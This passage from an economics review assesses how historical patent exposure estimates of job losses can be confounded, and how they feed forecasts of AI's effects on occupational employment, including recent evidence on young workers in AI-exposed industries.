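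Two of these checks can be combined. Among men, with controls for trends in each sector and for industry patenting, the ten-year estimate for mean exposure alone is −2.4 (standard error 1.3). Adding concentration to the equation changes the estimate to −6.0 (standard error 2.1). The evidence for a loss among men is therefore much clearer when comparing occupations with equally concentrated exposure than when comparing exposed occupations in general.

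### Earlier decline of the same occupation

An occupation may already be shrinking when the patents appear. Blacksmiths would have lost work as cars replaced horses even if nobody had patented a better forge. The estimated effect of patents on employment would be too negative if inventors patented machines mostly for declining occupations, and too close to zero if they preferred growing ones, which offer a larger market.

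Controlling for growth in the previous decade reduces the estimate for mean exposure alone by 27 percent over ten years and 18 percent over twenty. When the equation also includes concentration, the control reduces the ten-year estimate by less and makes the twenty-year estimate slightly larger. Some of each change comes from the smaller sample, which loses about a quarter of its observations because the control requires an earlier headcount. For example, there is no 1840 headcount from which to calculate growth before 1850.

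Sampling error also makes the control for the previous decade's growth less reliable. If the 1 percent sample for 1950 happens to include too few glaziers, their measured growth will be too low for the 1940s and too high for the 1950s, so a bad decade will seem to lead to a good one. The control also removes some real effects of technology, because an occupation exposed in one decade was usually exposed in the decade before, and older patents may have caused the earlier decline.

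A temporary slump should matter less as the gap grows. But suppose an occupation declines for fifty years because customers no longer want its product. Ten years of earlier growth are then a poor guide to the whole decline, which will still affect the later-window estimates.

### When labor shortages lead to patents

Employment can also affect patents. An employer who can't find enough workers, or has to pay them more, has a stronger reason to buy machines that replace them, and inventors have a stronger reason to develop those machines. Hémous, Olsen, Zanella and Dechezleprêtre (2025) found evidence of this among machinery makers, which patented more automation when low-skilled workers' wages rose in the countries where they did business.

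The direction of this bias depends on why labor is scarce or expensive:

- If fewer people want a job, its employment will grow slowly even without a machine. The shortage also attracts patents, so the estimate is too negative.
- If a minimum wage or a union contract raises pay, employers may hire fewer people and inventors may patent more machines, which again makes the estimate too negative.
- If demand for the occupation's work is growing quickly, wages and patents rise along with employment, so the estimate is too close to zero.

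Telephone operators are an example of the last case, because their numbers were still rising when AT&T began to replace them. A same-period comparison in the 1920s would have linked the new technology to employment growth.

Same-period estimates are the most vulnerable to reverse causation because a labor shortage early in a decade can lead to patents later in it. Measuring exposure before the employment change, as Kogan and colleagues do in their census estimates, avoids this. But it doesn't help if inventors can foresee a shortage, for instance because an occupation's workers are close to retirement. A boom or a brief shortage should have little effect on employment growth several decades later, but a lasting fall in the number of people willing to do a job will continue to distort the estimate.

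### An instrument based on breakthroughs in other fields

To isolate patents that were not a response to the labor market, Liu and colleagues use breakthroughs in one technology field to predict later patents in another. They assume that the earlier breakthroughs are unrelated to conditions in the occupations that the later patents affect. For instance, breakthroughs in information storage led to more computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and breakthroughs in railways led to more patents for other vehicles around 1900.

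They build the instrument in three steps. They first measure how closely each field's patents resemble patents issued in other fields 5 to 20 years earlier, and use this to weight the earlier breakthroughs. They leave out breakthroughs in the field itself. A statistical model then predicts the number of new patents in each field from these weighted breakthroughs. Finally, they calculate the predicted exposure of each task:

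predicted exposure = Σ (share of a field's patents in the previous decade that matched the task × the field's predicted share of new patents)

A task's predicted exposure is a sum over all fields. Suppose 10 percent of computing patents and 1 percent of railway patents in the 1970s matched a bookkeeper's task of adding up columns. If the model predicts that computing will account for 8 percent of patents in the 1980s and railways for 2 percent, these two fields contribute 0.0082 to the task's predicted exposure (0.10 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.02). The average and variance of predicted exposure across an occupation's tasks then serve as instruments for the occupation's mean exposure and exposure concentration.

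The results are close to the ordinary estimates. With concentration in the equation, the ten-year estimate changes from −13.2 to −13.5 and the twenty-year estimate from −21.2 to −23.7. According to Liu and colleagues, random errors in the exposure scores would make the ordinary estimates too small, while patents aimed at occupations with growing labor shortages would make them too large. Because the two sets of estimates are similar, the researchers think such shortages are unlikely to explain the link.

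That conclusion is too strong, partly because the two biases could offset each other. The instrument is also closely related to an occupation's past exposure, since it uses the share of patents that matched each task in the previous decade. An occupation that has always matched many patents because its work is manual will usually have a high instrument value too, whatever happened in other fields.

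#### How much the instrument relies on earlier matches

Researchers commonly measure the strength of an instrument with an F statistic, and a frequent rule of thumb is that it should exceed 10. In the ten-year equation with mean exposure alone, it is about 12,600. If the 3,212 observations were independent, this would imply a correlation of about 0.89 between the instrument and actual exposure:

√[12,600 ÷ (12,600 + 3,210)] ≈ 0.89

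This figure is rough because the observations aren't fully independent, but it is almost the same as the 0.90 correlation between an occupation's exposure in one decade and the next. The model that predicts patents from breakthroughs is much weaker, with coefficients averaging 4.2 times their standard errors. Most of the instrument's strength therefore probably comes from the earlier matches, and an instrument so similar to exposure itself will usually give a similar estimate.

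This could mislead. Suppose a lasting trait of occupations, such as how manual they are, accounts for 90 percent of the variance in exposure, and temporary differences account for the rest. Suppose also that the patents have no effect on employment, but the trait lowers employment growth by 14 log points a decade per unit, measured on the same scale as exposure. The instrument reflects the same trait, plus temporary differences unrelated to those in exposure.

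- Ordinary estimate: −14 × 0.9 = −12.6
- Estimate with the instrument: −14 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = −14

Both estimates are large and close together even though the patents had no effect. The estimate with the instrument is slightly larger, as it is in the actual data. If the patents did cause the employment change, random errors in the scores would also produce this small difference, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show which explanation is right.

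The instrument gives some protection against bias from a sudden labor shortage that leads to new patents in the same decade, but little against bias from the slow decline of manual work. When the only controls are initial task shares and mean exposure, the estimates with the instrument are −4.3 over ten years (standard error 1.7) and −5.9 over twenty (standard error 3.0). Without those controls, the estimates are much larger in magnitude, at −8.5 and −16.1.

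To test how much the breakthroughs contribute, researchers could randomly reassign the predicted patent growth among fields and recalculate the instrument. If the F statistic and the estimate barely changed, both would come from the earlier matches, and the agreement with the ordinary estimates would offer little new evidence. Liu and colleagues don't report this check.

Kogan and colleagues avoid much of the problem in their study of workers' earnings, which uses a similar instrument. They control for changes shared by a whole occupation, which removes the effect of any trait common to all bookkeepers. A lasting difference between bookkeepers in banking and in retail could still bias the instrument's estimates, but there is less room for bias than in the census comparison.

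### Data faults that grow with the gap

#### Changing occupation codes

Census officials revise the list of occupations from time to time, so a longer gap usually includes more revisions. Liu and colleagues handle this with three sets of codes: the detailed 1950 codes for many of the early comparisons, a merged version of those codes for others, and a version of the 1990 codes for changes that start in 1980 or later.

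As a result, the ten- and twenty-year changes from the same starting year often cover different categories. Employment change from 1930 to 1940 uses the merged codes, while change from 1930 to 1950 uses the detailed ones. Change from 1960 to 1970 uses the detailed codes, and change from 1960 to 1980 uses the merged ones. Subtracting one estimate from the other to find the loss in the second decade would therefore also pick up the difference in categories.

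Merging occupational categories usually hides losses. If 1,000 hand weavers lose their jobs and 1,000 people start tending power looms, a merged category of weavers stays the same size. Splitting a category can make losses appear where there were none. If the census gives loom tenders a new code, the old category shrinks by 1,000 even if the same people just changed machines. New technology is one reason officials revise the codes, so these errors may be related to exposure, and averaging over many occupations won't necessarily remove them.

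The data also count different people as workers over time, with everyone in the labor force included for 1850 to 1920 but only people with jobs from 1930 onward. An occupation with high unemployment in 1930 will therefore seem to have lost more workers since 1920 than it did. Unemployment was probably higher in exposed industrial jobs than in schools or offices, which would make the estimate too negative. This error affects any comparison that starts by 1920 and ends in 1930 or later. It doesn't affect later-window estimates that start in 1930 or afterward, though unemployment can still affect their growth rates.

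#### Occupations that disappear

An occupation whose employment falls to zero drops out of the equation because its log growth is undefined. The estimate therefore omits the most complete losses, and more occupations can drop out as the time gap grows. If new machines caused those losses, omitting them pushes the estimate toward zero.

Suppose ten exposed occupations have 1,000 workers each. One disappears and the other nine each lose 10 percent. Total employment falls 19 percent, from 10,000 to 8,100. Average growth across the nine that remain is −10.5 log points, equivalent to a 10 percent loss, so this average misses almost half of the decline.

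Small occupations can also seem to disappear by chance. In a 1 percent sample, such as those for 1950 and 1970, an occupation with 200 workers has a 13 percent chance of having nobody included (0.99^200 = 0.13). If it does appear, its sample count tends to be a little too high, because counts of zero are left out.

Researchers can keep vanished occupations in the data by measuring growth as the change in employment divided by the average of the starting and ending headcounts. This gives −2 for an occupation that disappears and +2 for a new one. Liu and colleagues use logarithms throughout, so their tables don't show how much the estimates depend on the choice of growth measure.

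An occupational category can also survive after the work it originally covered has disappeared. Liu and colleagues describe a machine for making window glass, patent 814,612, that replaced hand blowing within a generation. Wages of blowers and gatherers fell by 40 percent, and several skilled trades disappeared. The researchers' method matches the patent to glassworks operatives, a category broad enough to outlast those trades. If factories hired machine tenders under the same heading, the census could record only a small decline in employment even though the work had completely changed.

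### Tests that could separate the explanations

One test for other explanations is whether patents from the 1940s predict employment losses in the 1920s, which they can't have caused. The equation has to include exposure to patents in both periods, because occupations with many patents in the 1940s usually also had many in the 1920s. If it included only 1940s exposure, that exposure would predict the earlier losses even if technology had caused them.

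In the example of the lasting trait, if patents have an immediate effect of −13 and later patents have none, an equation with exposure from two neighboring decades will on average give −13 for the current decade and 0 for the later one. If only the trait matters, it will give about −6.6 for each. Because exposure in the two decades is so closely related, a standard error of 2 grows to about 4.6, so even a later-decade estimate of −6.6 would be less than two standard errors from zero. Using patents from several decades later would make the two explanations easier to tell apart if exposure became less similar over time. It would also leave out machines that firms were already using when their patents were granted.

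Researchers could also compare each occupation with itself over time, checking, for example, whether bookkeeping employment did worse in decades when the occupation's exposure was above its long-run average. This removes the effect of fixed traits, such as a permanently high share of manual tasks, but not of traits that change over time. If exposure fades at the rate in the earlier persistence example, following an occupation through six decades would make standard errors about 2.4 times as large, though a 13-point loss should still be detectable. The test would need the same occupation codes throughout, and errors in the task lists would matter more because most of the real differences in exposure are between occupations.

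| Test | Expected result if patents cause losses | Expected result if a lasting trait causes them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link later patents to earlier employment change, holding earlier exposure fixed | No link | A link | Not among Liu and colleagues' reported checks |
| Compare an occupation with itself across decades | Slower growth when exposure is unusually high | No link | Not among Liu and colleagues' reported checks |
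| Compare the same occupation across industries | Worse outcomes where more matching patents appear | No link, if the trait is the same in every industry | Kogan and colleagues find lower earnings since the 1980s |
| Compare places before and after a machine arrives | Losses begin when it arrives | No change when it arrives | Feigenbaum and Gross find losses among telephone operators |

The fifty-year estimates come closest to comparing an occupation with itself, because they control for exposure in the previous decade. Among occupations with the same earlier exposure, those with higher current exposure still lost employment. This weakens the explanation that the link comes only from a lasting trait of the occupations. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because in the example, controlling for the previous decade's exposure only reduces the false ordinary estimate from −12.6 to −6.6.

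The reversal for cognitive tasks around the 1960s is also hard to explain with a fixed trait, because a confounder would have to change direction at about the same time. The growing supply of educated workers could explain part of the reversal, since the employment advantage of educated occupations shrank, but those occupations still had an advantage after 1980.

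## Using past estimates to predict the effects of AI

The simplest way to predict AI's effect on jobs from past estimates is to multiply the estimated response of employment to earlier technologies by each occupation's AI exposure score. For example, if occupations with one standard deviation more exposure to earlier technologies had 8 log points less employment growth per decade, then an occupation one standard deviation above average in AI exposure is predicted to grow 8 log points less than average over a decade. Any confounding in the past estimate carries over to the forecast, which also assumes that AI will affect jobs as earlier technologies did.

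Webb used his estimates for robots and software to predict the effects of AI. He found that AI patents match high-skilled tasks. Exposure to robots is highest in low-paid occupations, exposure to software in the middle of the wage scale, and exposure to AI near the 90th percentile, according to a chart of Webb's that William Kerr reproduced in the discussion of Liu and colleagues' paper. Webb therefore predicted that AI would narrow the wage gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles without affecting the top 1 percent. The main assumption, which he stated, is that the historical pattern of long-run substitution will continue.

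Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) used household data and a separate economic model in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, and also concluded that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing high-income workers. This only weakly confirms the earlier forecast, because both forecasts depend on AI replacing well-paid workers rather than helping them.

### How Liu and colleagues built their forecast

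Liu and colleagues used past estimates less directly, to set one number in their model of tasks. That number is ν, which measures how readily firms replace labor with machines within a task. They infer it from the historical estimates for mean exposure (b) and exposure concentration (g), measured before rescaling to standard deviations:

b ÷ √g = ζ × η_m ÷ (|η_o| × √(ζ ÷ 2β))

If machine prices fell twice as much, b would double and g would quadruple, so the size of the fall cancels out of the ratio. With the other values fixed, ν is the only unknown, and the ten-year estimates give ν = 4.63.

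Small errors in the ratio have a large effect on ν. With the paper's other values, a ν of 4.63 corresponds to a ratio of about −0.53. A true ratio 10 percent smaller in magnitude would give a ν of about 3.4, and one 10 percent larger would give about 7.7. An error of that size is easily possible, since the standard error of the concentration estimate in the main ten-year equation is nearly 30 percent of the estimate. For an occupation whose tasks all see machine prices fall by one log unit, the three values of ν imply employment losses of about 13, 18 and 25 log points.

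Christina Patterson's objection to the concentration estimate also applies here. If concentrated exposure looks mild partly because technology didn't affect the core task, g overstates how much workers gain by moving to other tasks. Halving g would change the ratio to −0.75, but the model can't produce a ratio below −0.65, however large ν is.

The remaining inputs are assumptions about AI:

- AI can do cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn. Those that take one to five years count as half exposed, and those that take longer as unexposed. About a third of all tasks are exposed under this rule.
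- The quality-adjusted price of AI falls by about 14 percent a year, as computer prices did between 1984 and 2015. After ten years it is 78 percent lower.
- AI patents lead to new products, which raise demand for an industry's workers. If new patents equal 10 percent of an industry's existing stock, it gains about 0.5 percent more products.

The model starts from US employment in 2024 and covers the following ten years. The table gives predicted differences in annual labor demand growth, in percent. Middle-skill manual jobs are those in production, construction and transportation. The last column replaces the training rule with task scores that Tyna Eloundou and coauthors developed for language models.

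| Comparison | Main forecast | Without new products | With Eloundou's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated occupations relative to least educated | −0.65 | −0.71 | −1.21 |
| Managers relative to middle-skill manual jobs | −0.59 | −0.70 | −1.05 |
| Sales and professional jobs relative to middle-skill manual jobs | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.82 |
| Clerks and technicians relative to middle-skill manual jobs | −0.85 | −0.95 | −1.12 |
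| Occupations with the most women relative to those with the fewest | −0.53 | −0.57 | −0.56 |

Over ten years, demand for the most educated occupations falls about 6 percent relative to the least educated, and demand for clerks and technicians falls about 8 percent relative to middle-skill manual jobs. Occupations that need an average level of education do worst. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and its alternative runs don't vary ν.

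The forecast covers only AI's contribution, so educated occupations could still grow faster than others. Between 1980 and 2020, they grew 2.0 points a year faster than the least educated occupations, and past technology accounts for less than half of that gap. If the remaining 1.1 points continued, educated occupations would still grow about 0.45 points a year faster after subtracting the effect of AI. The predicted narrowing of pay covers only wages, and Liu and colleagues warn that income from capital could widen inequality at the top if few households own the new technology.

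### Which assumptions matter most

The direction of the forecast depends mainly on which tasks are assumed to be exposed to AI. Educated workers do more cognitive work, so a model in which AI replaces only cognitive work will predict losses for them. A model in which AI mainly runs machinery would predict losses for manual workers, even with the same ν.

The size of the forecast also depends heavily on how much of each job AI can do. The next table shows the solution to the model's equations for a single occupation, using the paper's values and holding the rest of the economy fixed. The price of each exposed task falls by the full ten-year amount.

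| Share of the occupation's tasks exposed | Employment after ten years, relative to an unexposed occupation |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3% lower |
| 50% | 8% lower |
| 75% | 15% lower |
| 100% | 30% lower |

Raising the share of a job's tasks that are automated from a quarter to half lowers employment by about 5 percentage points, but raising it from three quarters to all of them lowers employment by about 15, because workers no longer have other tasks to move to. Misjudging whether AI can do the hardest tasks in a job can therefore affect a prediction more than misjudging the easy ones.

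By late 2026, AI was doing work that the main forecast treats as half exposed or unexposed. For example, Meng and Chen (2026) disclose in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that two AI coding tools drafted text, wrote the code for the analysis and figures, and searched the literature. AI did many of the tasks without replacing the researchers, who took responsibility for the results. But people usually need years of training to do statistical research, and the forecast's training rule now understates what AI can do in expert work. Using Eloundou's scores, which don't apply that rule, nearly doubles the predicted loss for the most educated occupations.

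The price assumption has a similar weakness, because it describes a steady fall in the cost of tasks that AI can already do and treats the list of those tasks as fixed for the decade. When a new model can do a task that no earlier model could, the quality-adjusted price of doing that task by machine falls by far more than 14 percent.

Progress in robotics could change which workers lose. Kerr pointed to heavy investment in connecting AI with robots and said "all bets are off" about which occupations would face the greatest threat once the two are connected. A self-driving car, for instance, combines physical work with the judgment that drivers use in unusual situations, but the forecast counts a driver's manual tasks as unexposed.

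Kerr also gave a reason jobs with one remaining human task may be less safe than the model implies. If machines do everything in a warehouse except the last step, automating that step lets the owner redesign the whole building, since people no longer need to reach the shelves. The gain from automating the final task can be much larger than the wages it saves.

Michèle Tertilt questioned the prediction about women for a different reason, noting that many work as teachers, nurses and childcare workers, who may spend only a few hours on tasks that AI could do. Because the model gives every task the same weight, it may exaggerate the losses in those jobs. Dimitris Papanikolaou replied that the result comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative work, where the authors expect AI to do most of the tasks.

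### What has to carry over from the past

#### Replacement of labor

Past estimates can predict losses from AI only if AI replaces labor about as readily as earlier technology did. Most historical evidence concerns manual work. Liu and colleagues apply a single value of ν, estimated from all kinds of tasks, to an AI that does only cognitive tasks. They expect AI to replace cognitive work much as mechanization replaced manual work.

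The reversal for cognitive tasks around the 1960s, from employment gains to losses, is a reason to be cautious about applying past estimates to AI. AI could continue the losses, or it could bring gains again by making cognitive workers more productive. Liu and colleagues mention the second possibility but call it "perhaps highly speculative."

AI could also act like the labor-augmenting technology that Kogan and colleagues studied, which raised employment but lowered some existing workers' earnings. In that case, a forecast based on labor-saving machines would wrongly predict a fall in employment but could still correctly predict that some workers will be worse off.

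After the release of ChatGPT, US postings for routine jobs that are easy to automate fell by 13 percent, while postings for analytical, technical and creative jobs rose by 20 percent. These figures come from a study by Wilbur Chen, Suraj Srinivasan and Saleh Zakerinia, cited by Esposito and Zhang, that covered nearly all US job postings from 2019 to March 2025. Measured by postings, employers' demand for much of the high-skilled work in Webb's forecast was therefore still growing.

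#### Speed of adoption

A coefficient estimated from past data also reflects how quickly employers adopted past technologies. If firms adopt AI faster, job losses that once took thirty years could take ten, even if the total is the same.

Esposito and Zhang compare adoption by counting from the first widely usable version of each technology, which for generative AI they take to be GPT-2 in 2019.

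| Technology | Workers using it on the job | Years since first usable product |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 25% in 1984 | 7 |
| Personal computers | 46% in 1993 | 16 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | 45% in spring 2026 | 7 |

On this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer. The starting date matters because few people used GPT-2 at work. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached the same level in about three and a half years. Adoption by firms is lower, at 24 percent of US employers in October 2026. A worker who uses AI to draft emails counts as a user, so these figures don't show how many firms have reorganized jobs around AI.

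In the discussion of Liu and colleagues' paper, Katharine Abraham noted that faster adoption of AI could be more disruptive for affected workers than earlier, gradual changes. When adoption is fast, workers have less time to retrain or retire, and employers can achieve less of the reduction in jobs by hiring fewer young people.

In a simulation by Esposito and Zhang, the effect of AI on total paid hours depends heavily on how quickly it improves computing. They assume that AI makes computing 50 percent more efficient and that existing businesses need time to increase their sales. If the improvement arrives all at once, hours immediately fall by 4.6 percent. If the same improvement spreads over about seven years, hours never fall by more than 0.23 percent, because new products and growing sales create work almost as fast as AI removes it. These figures depend on assumed values.

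#### Creation of new work

When exposed occupations lost jobs in the past, other work was growing. Esposito and Zhang estimate that about 20 percent of US labor in 2018 was in job titles added since 1990, which was 1.09 times the losses in occupations that had shrunk relative to total employment. This ratio is an accounting comparison, so it doesn't show that technology caused either change, and it could differ for AI.

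Liu and colleagues' model includes new products but no new tasks or occupations. New tasks and occupations are especially hard to forecast. Kerr gave the example of smartphones, whose largest effect on the workforce so far has been ride-sharing. In the mid-2000s, someone listing the tasks a smartphone could do might have included navigation and payments without foreseeing a company that combined them.

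Esposito and Zhang cite early evidence from two studies, which found 10 to 20 percent more business formation in industries where AI can do more of the work of starting a company. Many of the new businesses are small, and a founder who works alone with AI creates no payroll jobs. If AI lets people start companies without hiring, business formation will be a poorer guide to future employment than it was in the computer era.

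### Job flows through early 2026

Esposito and Zhang scored 72 US industries by their workers' exposure to language models and compared job flows from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. The table gives the difference in job flows associated with one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points of 2019 employment. The comparison is between industries of similar initial size within the same broad sector.

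| Source of the employment change | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| New establishments | 0.24 | 1.91 |
| Existing establishments | −1.09 | 1.85 |
| All establishments | −0.85 | 0.98 |

None of the estimates is distinguishable from zero. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this result if AI spreads over seven years, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

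The result isn't evidence against Liu and colleagues' forecast either. At 0.65 percent a year, the gap between the most and least educated occupations would be about 2 percent after three and a quarter years. An effect of that size would be hard to detect in the industry data, where the difference between industries one standard deviation above and below the average has a standard error of about 2 points. The evidence is more useful against predictions of immediate mass job loss.

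A cruder comparison by Esposito and Zhang does find losses. It uses other researchers' list of the industries most and least suited to founding companies with AI. Total employment grew about 10.6 percentage points less in the most suited industries than in the least suited, with a standard error of 2.0. But the comparison covers only 27 industries and can't control for differences between sectors, so the two groups may have diverged because of other changes after the pandemic.

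### Losses among young workers

The strongest evidence of job losses is for workers at the start of their careers. Esposito and Zhang report that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records and found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. The data company Revelio Labs made a similar comparison and found a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers by August 2026, and 7 percent for workers of all ages.

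Meng and Chen tested this pattern with public data. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, both in the fifth of industries that is most exposed to language models and in all other industries. They then applied the same industry exposure scores to the years around two earlier recessions. The table gives changes in employment in log points, with standard errors in parentheses. The recent period runs from a 2021–2022 base to the end of 2025.

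| Workers | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | 6.2 | −9.0 | 8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | 2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | 6.9 |
| Relative change for young workers in exposed industries | −16.8 (4.7) | −19.3 (3.7) | −17.8 (4.6) |

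The last row is the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers, minus the same gap for older workers. In the recent period, this relative loss is about 16 percent, nearly four standard errors from zero. But young workers in the same industries had similar relative losses after 2001 and 2008, before employers used language models. Industries with high exposure to AI seem to cut back on young workers in downturns for reasons unrelated to AI.

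The earlier losses don't rule out an effect of AI now. Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both recessions but not in the recent period, although the recent increase is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The recent relative loss among young workers is far outside the usual range for periods without a downturn, which runs from about −8 to 8 log points. Meng and Chen could not rule out that higher interest rates contributed to this loss. When they randomly reassigned exposure scores among industries in the same sector, about 12 percent of the assignments gave a result at least as large as the original.

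A household survey shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Young workers' relative employment in exposed occupations was almost unchanged through June 2025 (−1.8, with a standard error of 4.0), then averaged −12.7 (5.6) from July 2025 to September 2026. It fell because their actual employment in those occupations barely changed between 2022 and the later period, while employment grew for young people in other occupations and for older workers in exposed ones. If each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, the estimate shrinks to −2.0 (2.0), so the result depends on the weighting.

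Records of which employers use AI could separate its effects from those of a weak job market, but studies that use such records disagree. Meng and Chen report that Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found slower hiring of junior workers at US firms that adopted AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no decline in early-career employment linked to adoption. Esposito and Zhang report that Humlum and Vestergaard's earlier estimates also ruled out changes of more than 2 percent in earnings or hours two years after adoption.

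The age pattern also only partly fits past experience. From their census results, Liu and colleagues expected AI to hurt younger workers less than older ones, since the young can learn new skills more easily. But those results also show somewhat larger losses among people entering an occupation than in the occupation as a whole. The recent losses would resemble this earlier fall in entry if employers are hiring fewer beginners, but would depart from the historical pattern if employers are dismissing young people who already have jobs. Meng and Chen's data can't show which is happening.
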